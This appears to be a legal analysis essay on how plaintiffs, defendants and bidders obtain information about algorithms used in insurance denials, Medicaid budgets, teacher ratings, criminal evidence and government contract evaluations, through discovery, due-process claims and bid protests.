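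The plaintiffs replied that a company cannot withhold the evidence needed to test an allegation just because it denies the allegation. Elkins agreed, and left for later in the case whether nH Predict decides anything. But the company's sworn statement that it did not use the tool for rehabilitation hospitals was enough to let it withhold those records. Plaintiffs can hardly contradict such a statement before they have seen any records of the software. Their own evidence on this point was also weak. One patient alleged that UnitedHealth had refused to authorize his inpatient rehabilitation, but the company's records indicated that it had approved the treatment.

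UnitedHealth also objected broadly to the burden of the requests. It had run 22 sets of search terms over the files of 16 people and some shared sources, and had 37,749 documents to review after removing duplicates. By February 2026 it had produced about 5,500 documents, or nearly 55,000 pages. Elkins responded mostly by trimming requests. The best example is the 300-patient sample, which spares the company from identifying thousands of employees but still gives the plaintiffs witnesses from well beyond their own eight cases. The *Scheduling Order* (2025) had already capped each side at 50 interrogatories (twice the usual number) and 50 document requests.

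### What can the plaintiffs prove without the code?

The plaintiffs have a fair chance of proving who decided when coverage ended, even without the model's source code. UnitedHealth had agreed to produce claims data for the proposed class and a sample of patient files. If those contain the model's estimates, an expert can compare each predicted date with the date on which coverage ended. A close match would not be enough by itself, because a good forecast would also match. The strongest evidence would be cases in which the patient got worse after the forecast, the patient's own doctor asked for more time, and coverage still stopped on the predicted day. A coordinator's poor evaluation for allowing extra days would explain why that happened.

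The plaintiffs probably cannot prove that an estimate was wrong for reasons inside the model. If nH Predict had been trained on data from patients whose insurers had already cut their stays short, its forecasts would repeat those cuts as if they were normal recoveries, and only the training data would be likely to expose the problem. The source code alone would reveal only part of how the model works, since much of what a statistical model does depends on the numbers it has learned from data. Without the rules and medical guidelines, the plaintiffs also cannot check the tool directly against Medicare's coverage criteria.

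Elkins refused to order UnitedHealth to hand over this material because it was irrelevant to a contract claim, not because companies may keep it secret. It would have mattered far more to the claims that UnitedHealth had acted unreasonably, which Tunheim had dismissed, or to a discrimination claim, which was not before her.

*AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026), a law firm's commentary on the case, also connects the discovery to whether the insurer kept its contractual promises. An insurer could weaken both the claim and the grounds for discovery by stating in next year's plan documents that software may help determine how long care lasts.

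### Since March

UnitedHealth did not comply within the 21 days it was given. It blamed the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records going back nearly nine years, and got an extra month, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) then moved the deadline to 6 May for the investigation documents and the names from the 300-patient sample, and to 20 May for disciplinary records.

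The next dispute was about damages. The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their plans, because their premiums were supposed to cover review by clinicians. Under this theory, they would not have to prove that each patient deserved more days of care. To calculate the overpayment, they asked for the bids UnitedHealth submits to Medicare when it prices its plans. UnitedHealth objected and raised a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices a company has filed with a regulator.

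In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers accused the company of offering discovery responses only if they consented to this defence. They refused. On 1 September, after a 41-minute hearing recorded in a *Minute Entry* (2026), Elkins allowed the defence anyway and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, May 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification and schedules the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip, because in September Elkins invited proposals to extend the remaining deadlines.

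### Other insurers, and an employment case

Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, faces a similar suit over nH Predict. According to a *Scheduling Order* (2026) from July, the two sides resolved their dispute over documents by agreement, and the plaintiffs consented to an additional defence. Such an agreement is quicker than a contested motion but gives the next plaintiff no ruling to cite.

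*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in California, concerns a simpler program called PxDx, which compares the code for a procedure with the codes for a patient's diagnosis and flags claims that do not match. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs accuse Cigna's doctors of using it to deny thousands of claims at once without meaningful medical review, although the company's policies allegedly promised that a medical director would decide. According to a ProPublica investigation cited in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the lawsuits are based on a misunderstanding of how the process works and when the company uses it.

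If the plaintiffs can get the times at which doctors signed off, they may not need to know much about the algorithm. A single time stamp proves very little, but thousands from one doctor in one afternoon would show how long the doctor could have spent on each patient.

Discovery in the Cigna case is much larger than in the Minnesota case and seems to have gone more smoothly. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties took their search terms, and their list of people whose files would be searched, from *Snyder v. Cigna*, a parallel class action in Connecticut. They also agreed to question each Cigna witness only once for both cases. They had completed at least eight depositions of Cigna witnesses and proposed 29 October 2026 for the class certification motion.

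In *Huskey v. State Farm*, an Illinois discrimination case, Black homeowners allege that the insurer's automated fraud screening subjects them to more delay and paperwork than white customers. They had no access to the software when they sued in 2022, so they relied on a survey of about 800 homeowners, which found differences in how State Farm had handled Black and white customers' claims. In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall let part of the case proceed under the Fair Housing Act. A survey is a good but expensive way for plaintiffs to get the facts they need before discovery. Because they allege unequal results, the plaintiffs also need outcomes for a large number of customers, and a judge would find it harder to dismiss the model's inputs and rules as irrelevant.

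In the leading employment case, *Mobley v. Workday*, the defendant is the software vendor. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and they rejected him every time. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday takes a position similar to UnitedHealth's, arguing that its customers, not its software, decide whom to hire. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software.

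That ruling matters for discovery as well as for liability. A plaintiff who sues only the employer has to subpoena the vendor, which can object that it is not a party to the case. Mobley can send document requests to Workday directly, and one case can cover its software across many employers. Most of the people the software affected don't know that it affected them. In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Workday objected that the group could be enormous because employers had rejected some 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. Lin held that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed. In July 2025 she included applicants screened by HiredScore, an AI product that Workday had bought, and ordered Workday to list the customers that had turned on HiredScore's features, as a first step towards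 finding people who might have a claim.

### Trade secrets and protective orders

Companies often call their models trade secrets, but they can rarely withhold relevant material entirely on that ground. Rule 26(c) lets a judge order that a trade secret "be revealed only in a specified way", and the parties usually agree on the terms themselves. In the Cigna case, a *[Proposed] Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) covers confidential, proprietary and private information.

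A company normally discloses source code under the strictest terms. The federal court for Northern California offers a model order for patent cases and others with highly sensitive material. Under that order, the company loads the code onto a secured computer with no internet connection. The other side's expert examines it there and cannot copy it to another device, but may ask for paper copies of limited portions. The company learns the expert's name in advance and can object, for instance if the expert works for a competitor.

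With such terms available, secrecy is a weak reason to withhold code that a plaintiff needs. UnitedHealth did not have to rely on secrecy because it had already won on relevance. The expert's time is a bigger obstacle than secrecy for a plaintiff with a small claim.

Under a protective order, a patient's lawyers may learn exactly how a model works but be unable to tell other patients, regulators or researchers. The sharing between the two Cigna cases reduces that problem, but only for people who have already sued.

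### Privilege, and chats with an AI tool

Privilege protects confidential legal advice, so a company cannot keep its AI oversight secret merely by having a lawyer at the meeting. If the committee discussed whether a tool worked and how staff should use it, most of that discussion is business rather than legal advice. The lawyer's advice on whether the tool was legal is probably privileged. UnitedHealth raised privilege over disciplinary records, and the plaintiffs complained that it had not identified what it was withholding. The March order did not decide how much of any particular document is privileged.

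Courts have also begun to decide whether a person's own chats with an AI tool are privileged. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a criminal case in New York, an executive facing fraud charges had used Claude to work through his defence and later given the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that the government could use this material because Claude is not a lawyer, its maker's privacy policy allowed disclosure of what users typed, and the executive had acted without instructions from his lawyers. Rakoff left open whether the answer would differ if a lawyer had told the executive to use Claude.

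Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan was more protective in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), an employment dispute. The plaintiff was representing herself, and her former employer demanded records of her use of AI in the lawsuit. Patti refused to order her to produce them. He applied the separate protection for material that a party prepares for litigation, and reasoned that typing something into ChatGPT does not disclose it to an opponent, because the program is a tool and not a person.

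The decisions differ partly because the facts differ and partly because the courts viewed that second protection differently. Rakoff tied it closely to the work of lawyers. The civil rule covers documents prepared "by or for another party or its representative", and that wording includes a party working alone. Neither ruling binds other courts, so a patient who asks a chatbot about her denial before she finds a lawyer risks having the insurer read the exchange.

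The insurer's own chats are easier to classify. An employee who asks a chatbot to summarize a patient's file or draft a denial letter isn't seeking legal advice or preparing for a lawsuit, so the prompt and the answer are ordinary business records. The patient can request them if they still exist and are relevant to a claim the court has not dismissed.

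## Must American governments show people the algorithm used against them?

UnitedHealth could withhold its software's rules because they were irrelevant to a promise about who would decide. A state agency that cuts someone's care has a weaker case for withholding such rules, because it must also obey the Constitution. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law, which normally means notice of the reasons and a fair chance to contest them. Property includes benefits that a person already receives by right and a public job that the employer can end only for good cause.

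In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required agencies to give their reasons and offer a hearing before ending welfare payments. Lower courts apply the same rule to reductions, as Brown, Richardson and colleagues (2020) explain in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*. Judges use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide what else an agency owes. They consider what the person could lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, how much an extra safeguard would help, and how much that safeguard would burden the government.

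In principle, this duty is a much better check than discovery, because the agency must give its reasons to everyone it acts against, before the loss and without a lawsuit. But in the best-known cases, people learned how the algorithm worked only after they sued, and their lawyers had to use discovery to get the explanation the agency should have given them at the start.

### Idaho's secret spreadsheet

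Idaho's Medicaid programme gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for help at home. Around 2011 many of those budgets fell sharply, some by more than 30%. Ritchie Eppink, then a legal aid lawyer, wrote to ask how the state had calculated them, and its attorneys replied that the system was a "trade secret". He helped thirteen people sue, and within weeks a federal court ordered the state to disclose the system. *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (Eppink, 2023) describes it as formulas in the hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet.

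The formulas were simple. An assessor recorded how much help a person needed with tasks such as eating and using the toilet, and the spreadsheet added or subtracted a sum for each answer. One woman's calculation started at $24,476.75. The spreadsheet subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further adjustments to reach her budget. Anyone who had the formula could follow the arithmetic, but it did not show why her age reduced her budget by that amount.

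Eppink's team asked one official after another that question under oath. Each witness named a colleague who might know, until the referrals led back to people the team had already questioned. The plaintiffs spent more than $40,000 on three experts, who traced the sums back to the data a state employee had used to derive them.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), Judge B. Lynn Winmill described the flaws in that data. The state had started with 3,512 participants' records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly erroneous. Many others had identification numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, or contained impossible figures, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The software ultimately used only 733 records, about a fifth of the original total, and these underrepresented one region of the state. Officials argued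 that the sample was still statistically significant. Winmill replied that the number of known errors suggested that many others had gone undetected.

The state estimated that the tool would set inadequate budgets for 10% to 15% of participants. When staff had reconsidered individual budgets, they had increased 62% of them. That figure probably overstates the tool's error rate, since people with bad budgets were more likely to ask for review, but it shows that human review was catching many mistakes. The state had since abolished that review, and it had never checked how many people received too little. A manager testified that the state had meant to test the tool regularly but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit, which delayed any attempt to fix the errors the lawsuit exposed.

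Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property. He also ruled on a booklet of scores that assessors used, owned by a private publisher. Participants could look at parts of it but could not copy it or use it at an appeal hearing, even though a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Winmill found that the risk of error outweighed the publisher's interest, and suggested a protective order limited to the scoring pages and worksheets.

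The lawsuit restored budgets to their earlier levels, and under a partial settlement the state agreed to let participants and the public inspect its budget methods. But the lawsuit did not produce a working replacement. The state chose another privately owned assessment, whose publisher sold the manual for $130 but would not let Medicaid recipients use it to challenge their scores. In 2023 another judge ruled that the state must disclose the manual to people appealing their budgets or find a new vendor (Lutz, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*, 2023). According to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the participants, 20 states and the District of Columbia used the same assessment.

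According to a 2025 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, the state had missed a June 2022 deadline and still had no new budget tool. The plaintiffs wanted the court to hold the state in contempt, while the state blamed unforeseen problems. By then, a special master, an outside expert the court had appointed in November 2024, was helping the two sides choose a tool.

### Arkansas and the missing diabetes codes

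Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled Medicaid recipient needed. The state then switched to an algorithm. Nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but the software used only about 60 of the answers. It sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for people whose care had been cut. State officials had chosen the hours for each group and later admitted in court papers that they had lost the data behind those choices.

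Bradley Ledgerwood, a town alderman with cerebral palsy, had his hours cut from 56 a week to 32, although his condition had not changed. State officials defended the algorithm as more objective than nurses, who they thought could show favouritism. They also said that some people had gained hours. But Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued them, said they had not projected how large the cuts would be, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

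The error came to light in federal court in 2016. De Liban asked Brant Fries, a professor who had helped design the algorithm, to work out by hand which group one of the plaintiffs, Ethel Jacobs, belonged in. Fries went through her assessment. After a break, the state's lawyer told the judge that the software had used the wrong calculation and that the state would restore her hours.

A vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, and The Markup (2020) reported that the two faults had lowered the hours of hundreds of people. Fries estimated that the diabetes omission had hurt about 19% of recipients, but he did not consider it an error because New York used the same version. The vendor accepted that the cerebral palsy fault was its mistake.

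Neither problem had come to light in ordinary appeals. By De Liban's count, only nine of 196 people who appealed had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who succeeded on procedural grounds. People appealing could dispute a nurse's answers but could not see that the software had mishandled them.

The federal judge ordered the state to give more specific notices. Each notice had to refer to the recipient's assessment, the group the software had assigned and the algorithm itself. The state changed its notices and kept using the algorithm.

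A separate suit in state court, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, stopped the state from using the algorithm, on grounds that had little to do with notice to individuals. An agency must normally tell the public and invite comments when it changes a general rule, and Arkansas had not mentioned its switch from nurses to an algorithm. The plaintiffs alleged an average cut of 43%, and the state's Supreme Court upheld an order suspending the reductions, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, a summary of the 2017 appeal. In May 2018 the trial judge barred the algorithm until the state properly adopted a rule. He repeated the order a week later, after the state issued an emergency rule to keep using the algorithm, according to Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

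Even then, the state could not simply go back to letting nurses decide. A federal Medicaid official wrote that her agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Legislators let the state readopt the algorithm but made clear that they wanted it replaced. The replacement was simpler but in one respect harsher. It found 30% of people in the programme ineligible for any care, and many lost their care before they could appeal, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side.

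### Must the notice mention the algorithm?

Courts disagree about whether governments must show people the algorithm used against them. The Arkansas judge thought they should. In Idaho, Winmill wanted the notice to explain which scores had changed and what the assessor had relied on, but Brown and colleagues note that he did not require it to mention the budget tool. A federal judge in West Virginia held that people could not meaningfully challenge a Medicaid formula whose factors and weights the state kept secret, but in 2018 he approved notices that did not name the replacement tool.

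The narrower kind of notice is good enough when the dispute is about a nurse's observations. It would not have helped Ethel Jacobs, whose assessment was accurate. She needed to know that a computer had turned it into hours of care, and how. Someone whose notice leaves out the software is led to look for errors in the assessment, which may be correct.

People can sometimes use public records laws to learn about an algorithm without first losing benefits. Legal Aid of Arkansas requested information about software that the state used to look for fraud in unemployment claims. The state refused, arguing that disclosure would harm law enforcement. The state's Supreme Court voted five to two to order the release, according to *Unemployment Benefits ID Checks*. The lawyers made the request because clients were waiting months for payments and they knew that the state had mentioned an algorithm to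 a reporter, according to EPIC's *How a Small Legal Aid Team Took on Algorithmic Black Boxing*.

More people may soon need such information. Medicaid and food assistance programmes will have stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks from 2027, and Axios reports that states are giving some of this work to AI.

### Houston's unrepeatable scores

Houston's school district used to rate teachers partly on their "value added", an estimate of how much they had improved their students' test results. A private company, SAS, compared the progress of a teacher's students with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. The district could cite low scores as a reason to end a teacher's contract.

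Nobody outside SAS could check a score. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which did not audit the results. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The plaintiffs' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having much greater access to the code than any teacher had. Correcting one score could change all the others, because the calculation compared teachers with one another. The district told teachers that it would not rerun the analysis for one person because of the cost.

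The teachers' union sued. In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case about air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over positive drug tests. The laboratory's urine samples had been destroyed before the controllers could have them retested, and an appeals court held that due process entitled them to a test of their own. Smith thought the teachers had an even stronger argument, since anyone with a urine sample can repeat a drug test, and experts disagreed far more about value-added scores.

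The district argued that a score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith did not believe this, because the district had a formal goal of removing at least 85% of the teachers the scores rated ineffective. But he accepted that the Constitution gave the teachers no right to SAS's trade secrets. He wrote that when an agency makes such decisions with a secret algorithm that denies due process, the right remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

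Smith found that nobody could tell whether the teachers' scores were wrong, though the ruling is often cited as proof that they were. He rejected the union's other claims, including one that the scores were irrational, partly because the union's own expert agreed that they were correlated with effective teaching. He refused to dismiss the teachers' claim about procedure but gave no final judgment for them, and the two sides settled in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement ended value-added dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the standard Smith had described.

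### Criminal cases: a secret score and two orders to disclose

The Wisconsin Supreme Court required less disclosure in *State v. Loomis* (2016), even though a defendant facing prison has more to lose than a teacher. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. The program's maker would not reveal how it weighted its inputs, and Loomis argued that he could not tell whether the scores were accurate.

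The court upheld his sentence. It reasoned that he could check the public records and his own questionnaire answers that the scores were based on, and that the sentencing judge would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as the score did not determine the sentence, but required a written warning that the weights were secret, that there was no validation study in Wisconsin, and that research suggested the program might rate minority defendants as high-risk too often.

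Checking the inputs would have revealed a wrong birth date or another person's conviction, but not a fault like the one in Arkansas, where the inputs were correct. The court's other safeguard relies on the judge to say how much the score mattered, and a judge may not know. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas cited *Loomis* in a footnote as an early case on similar due process issues, and noted only that the score there was not the determining factor in the sentence. Loomis had nothing comparable to the union's documents in Houston, which proved how much the scores mattered.

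New Jersey's appeals court has been more willing to order disclosure. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the prosecution relied on TrueAllele, a program that interprets samples containing several people's DNA. It calculates a likelihood ratio:

*probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unrelated person did*

A ratio of one million means that the data are a million times more probable if the suspect contributed than if he did not, which is different from odds of a million to one that he is guilty. The calculation depends on many modelling choices, and the defence wanted its expert to read the source code before the judge decided whether to admit the result. The developer offered to let the expert inspect it on conditions that included liability for $1 million if any of it leaked. It also pointed out that the program had about 170,000 lines of code,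 which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

The court ordered the state to provide the code under a protective order. A defendant must show a particular need for the code, and judges should consider the reasons experts give, how specific the request is and whether the court can protect the owner's secrets. Other courts have allowed TrueAllele evidence without disclosure of the code. A California appeals court refused to order disclosure in 2015, and New York's highest court upheld a conviction without it in 2022.

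*State v. Arteaga* (2023) concerned a facial recognition search. New Jersey police had security camera footage connected with an armed robbery, but their own analysts found no match. They sent the footage to New York City's police, whose analyst identified Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him out of sets of photographs. The court held that Arteaga was entitled to information about the program and its design, the databases searched, its error rates, any changes the analyst had made to the image, and the other candidates the program had returned.

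The list of candidates may have been the most useful item. A facial recognition program usually returns a ranked list of similar faces, and a person chooses among them. If Arteaga was one of many plausible candidates, the match is weaker evidence against him, and the list suggests other suspects. The witnesses' identifications are also weaker evidence, because a program that searches for similar faces is good at finding innocent people who resemble the robber.

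### When police do not record the search

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to give the defence any evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment. It later extended that duty to evidence known only to the police. Such evidence could easily include a poor match, or a second candidate who resembles the robber more closely.

The duty depends on somebody knowing that the evidence exists. Suppose a detective runs a facial recognition search, gets a name, shows a witness that person's photograph and writes only that the witness identified him. The prosecutor reads the report and sees an ordinary identification. The defence does not ask about facial recognition because nothing suggests it was used. Most criminal cases end in a guilty plea, so the detective may never have to testify about how he got the name. In October 2024 the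 Washington Post reported that police departments had often concealed such searches from defendants, sometimes by describing them in reports only as investigative means.

Defendants who find out about a search must also show that the missing evidence was material, which means a reasonable probability that it would have changed the outcome. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court refused a man's request for the other faces that a search had returned because he could not show that any of them resembled the person who had sold drugs to undercover officers, though he could hardly have shown this without seeing the pictures. The approach in *Arteaga* is better because it treats the details of the search as relevant before anyone knows whether they help the defence.

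A few states require disclosure by law, so the defence doesn't have to guess correctly. Washington State requires police to tell a defendant before trial that they used facial recognition on him. A Maryland law that took effect in October 2024 also requires that the defence be given the name of the system, the databases searched and the results that led to further investigation.

The newest laws cover police reports. Some departments use software that drafts a report from the audio of an officer's body camera. In 2025 Utah began requiring any report written wholly or partly with generative AI to carry a disclaimer and a statement that the officer has checked it for accuracy. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the report to name the program and the officer to sign to confirm the facts. The department must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report,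 along with a log of who used the program and which recordings the program used.

The draft matters because a defence lawyer can compare it with the recording and the final text. If the software wrote that the suspect "reached for his waistband", nothing in the recording supports this and the officer left the phrase in, the lawyer has good grounds to question everything else the officer signed. Without the draft, the officer can plausibly say that the words are his own recollection. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation reported that Draft One, a widely used product from the police supplier Axon, was deliberately designed not to save its original drafts. A disclaimer like the one Utah requires would not provide those drafts.

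California's law covers the use of AI to write reports, so an officer who finds a suspect with facial recognition and then writes the report himself has nothing to disclose under it.

### Is the source code necessary?

The best argument for disclosing source code is that programs do not always do what their makers describe. New York City's crime laboratory once used its own software to analyse DNA mixtures. After a federal judge ordered disclosure of the code in 2016, a defence expert found an undisclosed function that discarded some of the data before the calculation. Published validation studies had not revealed it. An outsider testing the program without the code might have noticed odd results in some samples, but would not have known which samples to try.

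Developers reply that scientists judge most instruments by how they perform, and that testing a program on hundreds of samples with known contributors is more informative than reading its 170,000 lines of code. This is reasonable if the tests were independent and resembled the case at hand. A program that works well on a mixture of two people's DNA may do badly on a mixture of four people's, and an average error rate can hide the difference. A defendant who has neither the code nor the chance to run such tests has to trust studies that the developer often took part in.

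The benefits cases support a middle position. In Idaho, the formulas alone would not have exposed the bad data, which the plaintiffs found through the state's records and testimony. In Arkansas, nobody needed to read the vendor's code, because Fries found the discrepancy by applying the correct method to one woman's answers. When a tool has fixed rules, a person can probably catch most errors that affect her with her own inputs, the written method and an independent recalculation. She needs the code when the recalculation fails and nobody can explain why, as in Houston.

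Source code would reveal less about a facial recognition program, because the program depends mostly on what it has learned from examples. The original image, the analyst's edits, the candidate list and error rates for images of similar quality would be more useful to the defence. Permission to run the search again on the same version of the program, if the police still have it, would also be more useful than the code.

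These challenges are expensive for the person affected. Before the Idaho case was over, Winmill ordered the state to pay $400,234.26 in legal fees under a statute that lets people who win civil rights claims recover their costs. In Arkansas, De Liban told the judge that it had taken hundreds of hours and thousands of dollars to get somebody to check Ethel Jacobs's hours.

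## Can a losing bidder find out whether AI judged its proposal?

A company that loses a large government contract can usually spend far more on lawyers than a Medicaid recipient can, and its lawyers may read the evaluators' notes within weeks of the award. But at least two companies have publicly alleged that a US agency used AI to judge their proposals, and neither is known to have found out whether that was true.

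Evaluators have good reason to want help from AI. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) describes overstretched staff who must review more proposals, and more sophisticated ones, under tight deadlines. A model can summarise a proposal, check it against the requirements and suggest strengths and weaknesses. Those suggestions matter most because, when an agency may pay extra for a better proposal, it usually justifies its choice by comparing the proposals' strengths and weaknesses.

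### How a protest runs

A losing bidder can start by asking for a debriefing, in which the agency explains the result. After a large negotiated competition, the agency must describe the significant weaknesses it found in the bidder's proposal, disclose the winner's price and overall rating, and answer reasonable questions about whether it followed the rules. It doesn't have to release the evaluators' notes. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, a law firm's advice to contractors, suggests asking at this point how much the evaluators used generative AI. The agency can answer vaguely, but a false denial could badly embarrass it later.

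Most protesters then go to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog. A company normally has ten days after the debriefing to file. The agency has 30 days to send GAO a report containing its defence, a statement from the contracting officer and the documents relevant to the company's arguments. The company's outside lawyers can read the rival's proposal and the evaluators' notes under a protective order, and they have ten days to comment on the report.

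GAO must decide a protest within 100 days. GAO (2025) told Congress that it met that limit in every protest in fiscal year 2025. That deadline leaves no time for depositions or written questions under oath. The lawyers can request specific documents, which might include an evaluator's prompts, if they explain why the documents are relevant. GAO can also hold a hearing with witnesses, but it did so in only three cases that year.

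GAO upheld 53 of the 380 protests it decided on the merits, or 14%. Protesters got some form of relief in 52% of cases, mostly because agencies chose to correct something before GAO ruled. Agencies don't have to report why they do this. If an agency discovers that an evaluator pasted proposals into a chatbot without permission, it can offer to re-evaluate them, and the protest will normally end before the protester learns the reason.

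GAO can only recommend a remedy. A company called ATP Gov won a protest over satellite terminals in December 2024, but it had not filed within five days of its debriefing. Filing by then would have suspended work on the contract. The company that had won the contract kept working, and the Air Force then refused to re-evaluate the proposals, citing cost, delay and national security.

### The second route

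A company can sue in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims instead of protesting at GAO, or after losing there. Protests at the court have increased while those at GAO have fallen, according to SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report*. A judge can block a contract only if the agency's actions were "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful, a standard the court quoted in *Threat Tec LLC v. United States* (2026).

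The government normally has to file the record of the whole procurement, which is usually more than GAO receives but still less than full discovery would provide. In *Axiom Resource Management v. United States* (2009), the appeals court above the Court of Federal Claims held that a trial judge had been too willing to add evidence to the record. It limited additions to cases where leaving the evidence out "precludes effective judicial review".

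A lawyer who wants an evaluator's prompts should therefore first argue that the record is incomplete, as the humanities scholars successfully did. This argument doesn't depend on *Axiom*, but it must overcome the presumption of regularity. Testimony is harder to get. In *Impresa Construzioni v. United States* (2001), the same appeals court let a losing bidder question a contracting officer under oath because the record contained no explanation for one of the officer's decisions. The case is probably the most useful precedent for a bidder who wants to ask whether a model wrote a finding, but the bidder must still identify a gap in the record that needs explaining.

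### One weakness at White Sands

TRAX International used both routes. The Army wanted a contractor to support testing at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and TRAX competed against Southwest Range Services, which already held the work. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) records how the Army rated them:

| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |
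| Management and staffing | Outstanding (1 significant strength, 2 strengths) | Outstanding (2 significant strengths, 4 strengths) |
| Continuity of operations | Good (2 strengths, 1 weakness) | Outstanding (3 significant strengths) |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |

The selecting official, who makes the final choice, decided that Southwest's proposal was technically better and worth an extra $29.4 million.

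TRAX's one weakness concerned its plan for reassigning the existing workforce. The evaluators thought TRAX planned to do this by mirroring the range's organisational structure. TRAX replied that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and that the relevant section described no such plan. The Army conceded that it had assigned the weakness by mistake.

TRAX lost anyway in May 2026 because GAO requires a protester to show competitive prejudice, meaning that it would have had a substantial chance of winning the contract without the agency's error. The selecting official had listed the weakness, but when he explained why Southwest was better, he relied on Southwest's strengths and did not mention the weakness. GAO added that continuity of operations counted for much less than management and staffing. It did not discuss whether the mistaken weakness had helped keep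 TRAX's continuity rating at "Good", which seems possible.

GAO's decision does not mention AI. TRAX had accused the chair of the evaluation board of bias but withdrew the claim. Much of GAO's analysis compares the Army's findings with the proposals. For instance, TRAX argued that Southwest had promised to keep 97% of the existing staff, not the 100% the Army credited it with. GAO concluded that the 97% referred to the start of Southwest's earlier contract in 2019, and that the new proposal did promise to keep everyone. The Army's finding would have passed that check whether a person or an AI model had written it.

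TRAX sued in the Court of Federal Claims in late July 2026. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*, the complaint attributes the weakness to a "classic AI hallucination, with made-up references to TRAX's proposal", and alleges that nobody on the evaluation board checked it. The complaint also alleges that the Army's records do not show whether a person or an AI tool identified Southwest's strengths. Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026) reports that TRAX alleges several hallucinations. The Army declined to comment.

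The public evidence for a hallucination is weak. TRAX points out, as the law firm Tully Rinckey notes, that the Army never explained how the mistake happened. But TRAX also says that the idea of mirroring appeared once in its proposal, and a hurried person could have misread that passage or attached it to the wrong section.

The allegation about Southwest's strengths could matter more than the one about the weakness, because the selecting official based his decision on those strengths. Even proof that an AI tool wrote them might not be enough. GAO examined the strengths that TRAX disputed and found them reasonable. The court doesn't have to agree with GAO, but TRAX would still need to show that some of the strengths were wrong or that the official simply adopted a machine's opinion. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

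### The allegation Salient abandoned

Salient CRGT, an IT contractor, bid to provide cloud services for the government's background check system. It lost to Omni and protested in June 2025. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs the system, agreed to re-evaluate and chose Omni again. Salient protested a second time, this time alleging, among other things, that the agency had used AI in place of its own evaluators.

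The contracting officer attested that "human evaluators" had assessed the bids, and Salient's lawyers did not respond to that statement in their comments. GAO treated Salient's allegation about AI as abandoned and dismissed it in a footnote to *Salient CRGT, Inc.* (2026), without deciding whether it was true.

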